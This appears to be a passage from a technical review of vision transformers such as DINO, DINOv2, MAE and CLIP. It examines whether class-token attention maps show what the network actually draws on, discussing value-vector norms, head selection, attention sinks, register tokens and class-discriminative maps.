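Masked autoencoders (MAE) show most clearly that a good map does not guarantee a good class token. MAE removes a random set of patches, processes the rest with an encoder, and trains a separate decoder to predict the missing pixels. The loss does not include the class token's output. Because the patch tokens attend to the class token, it can still change during training, but nothing requires it to summarise the image.

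In the nearest-neighbour test by Walmer and colleagues, MAE's class token was far less accurate than DINO's (45.19% against 76.06%), although their best heads overlapped objects to a similar degree. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kinds of network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that MAE's class token gives around 40 to 50% of its attention to itself, much more than DINO's does, and spreads the rest almost evenly over the patches. Averaged over all layers, the entropy of attention to the patches was 5.03 in MAE and 4.70 in DINO, where the maximum is 5.28. These values are equivalent to attending evenly to about 153 and 110 of the 196 patches.

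An almost even map can still outline an object, because the 60% test depends heavily on how the patches rank by attention weight. Suppose an object covers 49 of the 196 patches, and each of its patches gets one and a half times the weight of a background patch. The entropy is then 5.26, almost the maximum. At the 60% threshold, the mask contains all the object patches and 59 background patches, for an IoU of 49/108, or 0.45. A random 108-patch mask would score about 0.21.

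The findings differ partly because of how researchers measure and draw the maps. Walmer and colleagues scored the best head in each layer, while Przewięźlikowski and colleagues averaged over heads, and one selective head among twelve changes an average only a little. The usual picture also leaves out the class token's attention to itself. The object's patches can therefore score highest on MAE's map even when the class token receives little more than an average of the whole image.

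The accuracy of linear classifiers on ImageNet fits this account. With MAE, a classifier reached 67.8% using the class token and 65.8% using the plain average of the patch tokens. With DINO, the gap was larger, with 76.6% for the class token and 71.1% for the average.

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues then tested whether averaging MAE's patch tokens with better weights would help. They kept the tokens fixed, changed only the weights, and trained a linear classifier on each average.

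| Weights for averaging MAE's patch tokens | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 65.8% |
| MAE's class-token attention, averaged over heads | 67.8% |
| MAE's most concentrated class-token head | 66.3% |
| DINO's class-token attention | 70.9% |
| Weights learned together with the classifier | 71.6% |

DINO's attention map did nearly as well as the learned weights, even though those were fitted to the task using labels. So the map tends to mark places where even another network's patch tokens contain information that helps identify the object. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone that the map is linked to useful content. Concentrated attention was not enough by itself, since MAE's most concentrated head did barely better than equal weights.

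Better weights closed less than half of the gap to DINO's 76.6%. A more flexible classifier with its own twelve attention heads reached 75.4% with MAE's patch tokens, so the tokens contained much of the missing information. That classifier had many more parameters to fit and could also transform the tokens, so its result is not directly comparable with DINO's.

The nearest-neighbour figures also understate how much MAE's class token encodes about the object. The two networks differ by 31 points on that test but by only 9 with a linear classifier. Nearest-neighbour classification depends on the distances between whole vectors, while a linear classifier can use only the directions that matter. MAE's class token contains a fair amount of information about the object, but it does not place images of the same class close together.

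When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues trained MAE further, with labels and a classifier attached to the class token, accuracy rose to 80.0%. The class token's attention to patches became about as selective as in DINO, and its attention to itself increased further. Training the class token for classification thus changed both what it contained and how it attended. The experiment does not show that the more selective attention caused the higher accuracy, because the patch tokens also changed.

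### Changing the training on purpose

DINO and MAE differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of a better map. Experiments that change a single part of the training are more informative, but only one of the three that follow measured the map.

Nozawa and colleagues wanted each head of DINOv2 to concentrate on a particular region. For each training photograph they chose a random box and added two losses:

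- For the inside-focus loss, the teacher receives only the contents of the box. The student receives the whole photograph but uses only the last-layer heads that attend most to the box.
- For the outside-focus loss, the teacher receives the photograph with the box masked. The student again receives the whole photograph, but uses the heads that attend most to the area outside the box.

With both losses, the mean IoU of the head-averaged map on ImageNet-Segmentation rose from 63.67 to 67.29. The average entropy of individual heads fell from 0.88 to 0.75 of the maximum, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 52 patches instead of 106. Image classification accuracy fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8% with a linear classifier and from 81.7% to 80.3% with nearest neighbours.

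Other results from the same experiments suggest that much of the drop in classification accuracy comes from how the losses interfere with the class token, and little from the improvement in the map. Either loss alone left the map score almost unchanged, at 63.93 or 63.65, but reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy further, to 79.1% or 79.7%. When Nozawa and colleagues selected heads in the third-to-last layer instead of the last, the map score rose to 67.85 and linear accuracy recovered to 82.2%.

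Nozawa and colleagues suggest that classification suffered because ImageNet photographs usually have one main object near the centre, whereas their losses encourage attention to many regions. This can only be part of the reason, because the new model also did worse at finding similar images in COCO, where photographs often contain several objects. With one vector per photograph, the share of relevant images among the first 100 results fell from 54.2% to 52.7%. The new model did better only when a box marked the object to search for.

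Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, changed the attention formula in DINO's ViT-S/16. Softmax gives every token at least a little weight. Su replaced it in all layers with a function called entmax-1.5, which can set weights to exactly zero:

$$\mathrm{entmax}_{1.5}(z)_i = \left[\frac{z_i - t}{2}\right]_+^2$$

Here *z* contains the attention scores, the brackets turn negative values into zero, and the threshold *t* makes the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

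After 200 rounds of training, a linear classifier on the sparse-attention model's frozen patch tokens reached a mean IoU of 48.78 on VOC, compared with 42.80 for ordinary DINO. The accuracy of linear image classification from the class token rose from 69.50% to 70.06%. The segmentation score measures whether a patch token identifies what is at its position. Su did not score the attention maps, so the result does not show that sparse attention makes them follow objects more closely.

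The half-point gain in classification could be due to chance, since Su did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Two other changes, adding register tokens and processing the class token separately, also brought the accuracy to about 70%, with VOC scores of 44.34 and 46.22. So the patch tokens of these networks differed a good deal in quality, although the class tokens were almost equally good for classification.

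Su also measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside a box around the object. This happened more often in early layers than in late ones, yet the early layers' patch tokens were worse for segmentation. This measure uses token similarity instead of attention weights, but here too a closer match with the object did not mean better features.

Marouani and colleagues gave the class token and the patch tokens some separate learned weights, reasoning that the two have different jobs. In a large DINOv2 model, they separated the normalisation steps in all layers and the query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers. The tokens still exchanged information through attention. The average segmentation score over three datasets rose from 64.5 to 66.6, and linear classification accuracy changed from 85.4% to 85.2%. As in Su's experiment, a linear classifier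 predicted the segmentation from the patch tokens, and Marouani and colleagues did not score the attention maps.

| Change | Spatial test uses | Segmentation score (mean IoU) | Linear accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing losses (Nozawa and colleagues) | Attention map | 63.67 → 67.29 | 82.6% → 81.8% |
| Sparse attention (Su) | Patch tokens | 42.80 → 48.78 | 69.50% → 70.06% |
| Separate processing (Marouani and colleagues) | Patch tokens | 64.5 → 66.6 | 85.4% → 85.2% |

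The segmentation scores come from different models and datasets, so only the change within each row is meaningful. In all three experiments, the spatial score rose by at least two points and classification accuracy changed by less than one point.

Nozawa and colleagues also tested the patch tokens of their large model, and the results show that the two kinds of spatial score can move in opposite directions within one network. With both focusing losses, the attention map improved, but the patch tokens' score on VOC fell from 81.13 to 80.89. On two other datasets, the patch tokens' score fell by about a point on one and rose by about half a point on the other.

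### How far maps and representations move together

A class token generally attends more selectively when it is trained to summarise the image, as DINO's is. MAE's token has no such task in pretraining, but its attention became more selective once training with labels gave it one. Selective attention may not outline the object, however. In the comparison by Walmer and colleagues, the network trained with labels had the most accurate class token but poor last-layer attention maps.

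Among networks whose class tokens all have a summarising task, the quality of the map is a poor guide to the quality of the token. Larger models can even have worse maps but better tokens. In the DINOv2 models that Nozawa and colleagues trained without the focusing losses, the maps scored 68.32 on ImageNet-Segmentation for the base model and 63.67 for the large one. In the DINOv2 models that Marouani and colleagues trained on a larger set of images, linear classification accuracy was 80.4% for the base model and 85.4% for the large one.

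These comparisons judge the class token by classification accuracy, which is a limited measure. Two class tokens can give the same accuracy even if one depends on the object and the other partly on its surroundings. The focusing losses may have changed how much the class token depends on the background without much effect on accuracy. Testing this would require measuring how the class token responds to changes in the object and in the background, with and without these losses.

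## How much each patch contributes once value vectors and heads are counted

The last attention layer adds a sum of scaled value vectors to the class token, and the attention map shows only the scale factors. A bright patch can therefore contribute much less than a dim one. How often this happens in DINO is largely unknown, because most direct measurements come from language models or from earlier layers. Experiments on whole heads give the maps more support, since in the larger DINOv2 models, the heads that attend to an object tend to bring information about it into the class token.

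### The sum behind the map

Cutting the matrix *W*, which combines the heads' outputs, into one block of rows per head, *W*ₕ, turns the class token's update into a sum over heads and tokens (leaving out constant bias terms):

$$z' = z + \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} a_i^{(h)}\,u_i^{(h)}, \qquad u_i^{(h)} = v_i^{(h)}\,W_h$$

Here *u* is the projected value vector, which a token would add to the class token if it received all of a head's weight. In ViT-S/16 the double sum has 1,182 terms, one for each of 197 tokens in each of six heads, and every term is a vector of 384 numbers. The usual pictures show only the weight *a* for the 1,176 terms that belong to patches.

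Suppose one head, in the photograph of the boat, gives a boat patch a weight of 0.7 and a water patch a weight of 0.3. If the boat patch's projected value vector has length 0.2 and the water patch's has length 2, the boat patch contributes a vector of length 0.14 and the water patch one of length 0.6. The boat patch is more than twice as bright on the map, but the water patch contributes over four times as much. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. This mismatch would disappear if all value vectors had the same length, but DINO's training does not require that.

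Length can mislead too, because the contributions are vectors and can cancel. Suppose the water's weight is split between two patches, 0.15 each, whose value vectors have length 2 and point in opposite directions. Each contributes 0.3, the two cancel exactly, and only the boat's 0.14 remains. One way to allow for this is to measure how far each contribution *c* points along the total *Δ*:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{c_i \cdot \Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

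These shares add up to one, and a contribution that works against the total has a negative share. If the boat's vector is at right angles to the water's, the three measures disagree completely:

| Measure | Boat | Both water patches |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 70% | 30% |
| Length of contribution | 19% | 81% |
| Share of the total | 100% | 0% |

If one water patch were missing, the softmax would spread its weight over the remaining two patches, and nothing would cancel the other water patch's contribution. The total would grow from 0.14 to about 0.39, and most of it would come from the water. So even the last row doesn't show what the class token would lose without the water.

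### How much value vectors vary

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each weighted, transformed vector instead of the attention weight alone. They called this norm-based analysis and applied it to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages.

On average across heads, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The largest discrepancies between weight and contribution involved a few special tokens. BERT's separator, the marker after each passage, received very large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave it more weight also tended to give it a shorter vector. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

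If DINO's patches behaved like ordinary words, its maps would be a noisy but usable guide to how much each patch contributes, but any patches that behaved like separators would be bright in the maps and contribute almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the separator as a token that receives a head's attention weight when the head has no useful information to add, since the weights must sum to one.

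Something similar happens in vision. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that in language models that also process images, the image tokens with very high attention weights have much smaller value vectors. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) examined the giant DINOv2 model for attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention. In one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, the value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the final patch tokens, but blocking attention to the sinks caused disruption, presumably because the attention then shifted to tokens with ordinary value vectors.

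A second group of sinks affected the result in much the same way in every image. Replacing a sink's value vector with one from another photograph changed the result far less than inserting an ordinary value vector did. Such a contribution can have a large magnitude and still carry little information about the particular photograph. However, these experiments measured the effect on patch tokens, so they do not show how common either kind of sink is in the class token's last-layer map.

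Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, come closest to a full account of what each patch contributes in DINO. They split the final class token into contributions from attention heads and feed-forward steps, then split the heads' contributions by token. This extends a method that *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) introduced for CLIP. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so researchers can compare its contributions with written descriptions. To allow the same comparison for other networks, Balasubramanian and colleagues trained linear maps from those networks' contributions into CLIP's space.

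The resulting heatmap shows how much each token pushes the class token towards a description, based on the length and direction of the value vectors as well as the attention weights. For DINO, this map classified 75.8% of pixels correctly as object or background. GradCAM, which weights a layer's features by the gradient of a class score, reached 70.5%. A method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that passes relevance scores back through all the layers reached 73.1%. The comparison did not include plain attention weights, so it is unclear how much the value vectors helped. Like an attention map, the heatmap does not show what each token had already picked up from other patches.

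An ablation in *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of length, though in a vision transformer trained with labels. Their explanation method combines attention weights with gradients for a class. Combining all the layers instead of using a single step raised its mean IoU, which measures only overlap with objects, from 33.42 to 58.34. Adding the change in each token's length raised it to 59.59, and adding the change in direction raised it to 60.29. In that model, at least, correcting for length made a small difference compared with including the other layers.

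### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so weights chosen afterwards for a single example may be ones the network would never produce. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

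Most of these models were recurrent networks, which process text word by word, so the results do not transfer directly to DINO. The argument about alternative weights still applies, because attention outputs a weighted sum of value vectors. If two patches of water have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other changes the map but not the output. After eleven layers of mixing, many patches probably have similar value vectors, so a range of maps could produce nearly the same class token.

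The reply also applies to DINO. The keys that determine the attention weights come from the same tokens as the value vectors, so an invented map might not be one that any image could produce. The exact pattern of brightness may not matter, since other maps are possible, but the actual map still records which tokens the layer drew on. Neither argument establishes how much those tokens contributed, which depends on the value vectors.

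### Why averages and best heads can mislead

Each head in the sum has its own value vectors and its own block of *W*, so the same attention weight can mean a large contribution in one head and a small one in another. A picture that combines several heads' attention maps doesn't show this difference.

Suppose the boat photograph has two heads:

| | Weight on boat | Weight on water | Length of projected value vectors | Boat's contribution | Water's contribution |
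|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Average weight or total contribution | 0.55 | 0.45 | | 0.58 | 1.62 |

The averaged map is brighter on the boat, but the water contributes almost three times as much if all the vectors point the same way, so that their lengths can be added. Showing only head A, which outlines the boat best, would be worse because that head supplies only a tenth of what the layer adds.

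Averaging can also hide differences between heads. If one head attends to the boat, another to a pier and a third to the sky, their average may look like attention to everything. A picture of only the best head leaves out the last-layer heads that Rawlekar and colleagues found to rarely group patches by object, even if those heads contribute a lot.

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how much the heads differ. Researchers at Kioxia have described DINOv2's heads in two different ways. In *Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval*, Nozawa, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the heads of the public base, large and giant models as clearly distinct, and those of the small model as less so. In 2026, Nozawa and colleagues described the heads of a large model they had trained on ImageNet as often too similar. Both descriptions rest largely on looking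 at the attention maps. The training data may explain some of the difference, since the public models were trained on many more images.

### Keeping only the heads that attend to a region

The 2025 paper also tests whether a head's map says anything about what the head contributes. A user marks a region *R* of a photograph, such as a box around one object. For each last-layer head, the method adds up the class token's attention to the patches in the box:

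$$A_h = \sum_{i \in R} a_i^{(h)}$$

It keeps the heads with the highest totals, usually five, and sets the outputs of the others to zero. It then multiplies the remaining outputs by the number of heads divided by the number kept, so that the attention step does not become too weak. It does not change the image or the network's weights.

Nozawa and colleagues used the resulting class token to search for similar images. They took each box around a labelled object in 5,000 COCO photographs as a query and searched another 118,287 photographs. For DINOv2 models with registers, the table gives the percentage of the first 100 results that contained the right kind of object.

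| Model | Heads | All heads | Five selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Base | 12 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Large | 16 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Giant | 24 | 58.5 | 60.7 |

In the three larger models, the method moves the class token towards the object in the box. It also worked with CLIP, raising the base model's score from 52.6 to 55.7. The small model hardly improved, which is unsurprising because the method removed only one of its six heads. Removing more did not help either, and Nozawa and colleagues suspect that the small model's heads are not specialised enough.

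The gains support read-out, at least when comparing heads, because choosing heads by where they attend would not favour the object in the box if the maps had no connection to what the heads contribute. The boxes don't have to be precise. A single point on the object did almost as well as a box in the large model (61.2 against 61.3), and randomly shifting and resizing the boxes lowered the score only to 60.6.

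However, some of the gain comes from making the selected heads stronger. In the large model, the factor is 16/5, so each selected head counts 3.2 times as much as usual. Without this amplification, the score was 59.8, about halfway between 58.4 and 61.3. Selecting parts of the output after *W* is applied gave no gain, with scores of 58.3 without amplification and 57.9 with it. Since *W* mixes the heads, those parts presumably no longer correspond to individual heads. This result makes it less likely that removing just any part of the output would have raised the score, but choosing five heads at random, or the heads that attend to a different object, would be a better control.

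The method also does not test the patches within a head. A selected head may give 40% of its weight to the box and 60% to the rest of the image, and the method keeps both parts. Nozawa and colleagues instead restricted the attention of all heads to the box. The score rose to 59.9, about the same as for selected heads without amplification. So the class token can use the tokens inside the box, but restricting it to them had only a modest effect, as expected if those tokens already contain context or if much of the class token comes through the skip connection.

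The experiment also does not establish reliance, because it changes only the last layer, after the network has processed the whole photograph. In one example, where the query was a baseball bat, the surroundings helped. Cropping or masking the photograph made the results much worse, but head selection improved them.

### Components that carry the background

Balasubramanian and colleagues removed parts of DINO that carry information about an image's background. They used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. A classifier that uses the background does well when a waterbird is over water but worse when it is over land.

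They scored DINO's heads and feed-forward steps by how closely each one's contribution tracked the location, and selected ten that were associated with location but not with birds. They then replaced the contribution of each with its average over the dataset, which removes the information specific to each image.

| Image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 98.5% | 94.4% |
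| Waterbird over land | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Landbird over water | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Landbird over land | 98.2% | 95.6% |

Removing the location components raised accuracy by 11 points where the background had been misleading and lowered it by three or four where the background had helped. DINO's class token therefore contained information about the background that the classification depended on. The removal did not destroy the information about the birds, so the two kinds of information are at least partly separable.

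The ten components could come from several layers and include feed-forward steps, so the experiment does not show that the last layer's attention was responsible. It still shows why an attention map that outlines the bird cannot rule out a dependence on the water behind it, since components not shown in the map can add information about the background to the same final vector.

### Maps for a chosen class

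A plain attention map is also limited as an explanation because it is the same whichever prediction one wants to explain. If a photograph shows a burger and a hot dog, the network computes the class token's attention before any classifier scores either food, so both predictions have the same map.

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, addressed this with gradients. They froze a DINO ViT-S/8 model and trained a linear classifier on its final class token, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The score of token *i* for class *c* is

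$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

Here *T* is the token as it enters the last attention layer, after normalisation, and *f* is the classifier's score for the class before conversion to a probability. The derivative measures how quickly the score changes with one of the token's numbers. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding up the products estimates the token's contribution to the score. The estimate would be exact if the score depended linearly on the token. Positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it.

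The link to the attention map becomes clear with a single head. Leaving out bias terms, the softmax formula gives the following for a patch:

$$S_{i,c} = a_i\Big[\,g \cdot v_i + s_i\; g \cdot (v_i - o)\Big]$$

The vector *g* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output *o*, and *sᵢ* is the patch's score before the softmax. The first term measures the patch's weighted value vector only in the direction that changes the class score. The second accounts for the patch's effect on the attention weights, since changing its key shifts attention between it and the other tokens.

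Both terms contain the attention weight, so a patch with almost no attention usually gets a score near zero. Brocki and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their experiments and suggested that the effect on the weights vanishes, although they had no theoretical reason for it. The pattern follows from the softmax without that assumption. So the class-specific map keeps much of the plain map's outline but adds the value vectors and a sign.

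The test of the maps used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several objects. To compute the fidelity score, pixels were blurred from most to least important and then in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two curves of the classifier's output, so a higher value means the map ranks pixels better. Class discrimination was measured by how much the fidelity score dropped when the map was replaced with the one for another object in the photograph.

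| Method | Fidelity | Class discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 393 | 0 |
| Class-discriminative map | 632 | 739 |
| Same, averaged over 50 noisy copies | 827 | 823 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 293 |
| GradCAM | 643 | 681 |

The attention map's class discrimination is necessarily zero. Its fidelity is well above zero, so its bright regions matter more to the classifier than its dark ones, but every other method in the table ranks regions more accurately. The new method's advantage is partly due to the choice of photographs. On 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images, relevance propagation, a later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, did best on the blurring test.

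A second version needs no classifier. Brocki and colleagues averaged the class tokens of 30 images of one subject, such as zebras, and computed which tokens make a new image's class token more similar to that average. In a photograph of an elephant, the wrinkles on the trunk increased the similarity to zebras, perhaps because they resemble stripes. This version suits DINO because its class token isn't tied to labelled classes. It also shows that which patches matter depends on which aspect of the class token is being examined.

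Both versions cover only the last layer and the classifier. They don't show where the tokens entering the last layer got their content.

### A comparison on medical images

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared plain attention with GradCAM and the earlier Chefer method, which passes relevance back through all the layers. They trained ViT-B/16 models on four diagnostic tasks, each starting from DINO weights or one of three other sets. Medical experts drew boxes around the diseased area in 50 images per task.

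One test, the pointing game, checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the expert's box. The other draws a box around the top 5% of the map and computes its IoU with the expert's box. These are the results for the models that started from DINO:

| Task | Pointing: GradCAM | Pointing: attention | Pointing: Chefer | IoU: GradCAM | IoU: attention | IoU: Chefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
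| Colon polyps | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Breast tumours | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Inflammation of the oesophagus | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bone abnormalities | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Attention had the best single point on three tasks, and the Chefer method had the higher IoU on all four. With 50 images per task, the gap between 0.90 and 0.86 for bones is only two images, while the one between 0.68 and 0.86 for polyps is nine. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the most important location and the Chefer method for other purposes.

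The tests measure agreement with experts, though, and a model may use different evidence than an expert would. On the oesophagus task, a network trained from scratch diagnosed 69% of images correctly, compared with 85% for one that started from DINO. Yet the attention of the network trained from scratch peaked inside the expert's box in 98% of the annotated images, slightly more often than the better model's, so a doctor could not have told from the two maps which model to trust. The boxes on this task are large, which makes them easy to hit.

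## What the class token takes from registers and from its own earlier state

A class-token attention map shows only patches, but the last layer can also use tokens that don't correspond to any patch, as well as the class token's earlier vector. In the small and base versions of DINOv2, nearly all of what the last attention step gathers comes from patches. This is not true of the large and giant versions, where even a map that outlines the object cleanly may show only a minor part of what that step gathers. The original DINO models probably behave like the smaller DINOv2 models, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them.

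### Patch tokens that no longer describe their patch

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) noticed that DINOv2's attention maps had small, very bright spots, often on plain background. Networks trained with labels or captions had them too, but DINO did not. In DINOv2, the spots coincided with patch tokens whose final vectors were about ten times as long as usual. Most patch tokens in the giant model had a length below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, the cutoff they chose for a high-norm token. On a grid of 256 patches, that is about six tokens.

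The high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them. They usually formed where a patch looked much like its four neighbours, and more often near the edge of the image than in the centre.

Darcet and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained on frozen vectors, to find out what these tokens contained. Each probe received a single token from the giant model and predicted either the image's class or the token's position in the grid.

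| Token | ImageNet class | Aircraft model | Car model | Position in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% | |
| High-norm patch token | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 22.8% |
| Other patch token | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 41.7% |

A probe could thus identify the aircraft from a high-norm token that began as a square of empty sky elsewhere in the photograph, but seldom from an ordinary patch token. The high-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the probes on the giant model and found even larger gaps. Probes on high-norm tokens predicted the right ImageNet class 68.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for other patch tokens, but the right position 7.6% of the time, compared with 45.5%.

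Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks learn to recognise patches that contain little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot over the sky in an attention map can correctly show where the last layer found its content, even though that content is about the whole image rather than the sky.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed that the positions of these spots depend only loosely on the image. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they traced the high-norm tokens (those with long vectors) to fewer than ten neurons, which are single numbers inside the feed-forward steps. By switching these neurons on at chosen positions and off everywhere else, they moved the high-norm tokens around the image, even arranging them in the shape of a heart, and the class token's attention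 moved with them.

They could also move the long vectors out of the image and into an extra, untrained token. This cleaned up DINOv2's maps and left the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet at 86.3%. The same weights can therefore produce a spotty map or a clean one with an equally accurate class token, so it hardly matters where the long vectors are. The network does need them somewhere, because switching the neurons off in OpenCLIP without giving the vectors a new place lowered its accuracy by about 20%.

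However, long vectors and bright spots do not always occur at the same positions. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw prominent spots in the large DINOv2 model's attention maps where the final vectors had ordinary lengths. They also found high-norm tokens in small networks trained with labels or captions, so network size is not the only cause of these tokens. They found none in the small DINO model or the base DINOv2 model.

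### Masking the bright spots in CLIP

If the bright spots supply something the class token needs, removing them from the last layers should make the class token worse. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large CLIP model in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*. They classified a patch token as a sink if the class token attended to it more than to itself in a middle layer. In the final layers, they replaced the sinks with nearby ordinary tokens.

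The class token improved slightly. When CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, the right one came first in 37.5% of searches on COCO, up from 35.3%, and in 67.0% of searches on Flickr30k, up from 65.2%. Finding the caption for a photograph improved by similar amounts. So the class token needs little of what the brightest positions in CLIP's late maps contribute. Lu and colleagues argue that these positions draw attention away from more informative patches. They also found that once the sinks have formed, their value vectors are unusually short, as are those of one group of sinks in the giant DINOv2 model.

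This is consistent with the damage Jiang and colleagues caused by switching neurons off, because they intervened before the long vectors formed, while Lu and colleagues waited until the middle layers had used them. When Lu and colleagues masked sinks earlier, other patch tokens became sinks in their place, one after another. They did not report the retrieval test for DINOv2, which is trained without captions, so its class token may depend more on what its high-norm tokens store.

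### Moving the storage out of the picture

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem of the bright spots by adding a few register tokens to the input, which gave the network a separate place for global information. A register starts from a learned vector, like the class token, but the network discards it after the last layer.

Darcet and colleagues retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT III with registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three. In DINOv2, high-norm tokens now occurred only among the registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the maps, but they used four because having more than one improved other results.

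Registers made the patch tokens more useful for finding objects. LOST, a method that locates an object by comparing patches, placed its box correctly in 55.4% of VOC 2007 photographs, up from 35.3% without registers, though LOST still did better with the original DINO, at 61.9%. The class token changed much less, with its ImageNet accuracy in a linear test rising from 84.3% to 84.8%.

Probes suggest that the information stored in high-norm patch tokens moved to the register without changing much. On the aircraft photographs, a probe on a high-norm patch token identified the plane's model 73.3% of the time in a network without registers. In a network with one register, the high-norm patches were gone, and a probe on the register scored 71.1%. A probe on the class token scored 84.6% without the register and 85.2% with it.

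The maps leave out the class token's attention to registers and to itself. They would therefore look clean even if the class token took as much from this stored information as before. Checking whether it does requires examining the last layer's sum, not just a map of the patches.

### Patches against registers

Lappe and Giese tested the patch integration assumption, which treats the class token as a weighted average of patch features. For one head, and leaving out the matrix *W*, the class token after the last attention step is

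$$z' = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}} + \underbrace{a_0 v_0}_{\text{own value}} + \underbrace{z}_{\text{skip part}}$$

The attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. The assumption holds if that sum alone would give much the same result as the whole.

Lappe and Giese first compared how much attention the last layer gives to patches and to registers in four public DINOv2 models, using photographs from COCO. The small and base models attended mainly to patches, while the large and giant models gave registers much more weight. In the giant model, the split varied widely between photographs, and for some the patches received almost no attention.

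But attention weights alone do not show how much the registers add, and registers might only repeat what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore computed the last attention step twice more, once with all weights on registers set to zero and once with all weights on patches set to zero. They left the skip connection out of this comparison. To judge how well each restricted output matched the full one, they used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

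$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

Each row of *X* is the full output for one image, and the same row of *Y* is the restricted output for that image, both after subtracting the average over all images. The table *XXᵀ* shows how similar the images are to one another in the full output, and *YYᵀ* shows the same for the restricted output. CKA is 1 if the two tables are identical up to an overall scale and 0 if they have nothing in common.

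When each output is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation. Suppose the full output separates boats from dogs, and compare it with three possible patch-only outputs, all invented:

| Output | Boat by day | Boat at night | Dog by day | Dog at night | CKA with full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Patch-only, first case | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Patch-only, second case | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.8 |
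| Patch-only, third case | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first case doubles every number, which doesn't change CKA. In the third, the patches separate day from night but don't help tell boats from dogs. This kind of measure suits the class token because people mostly use the token to compare images.

In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match became much worse as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output better. The pattern was the same for ImageNet images.

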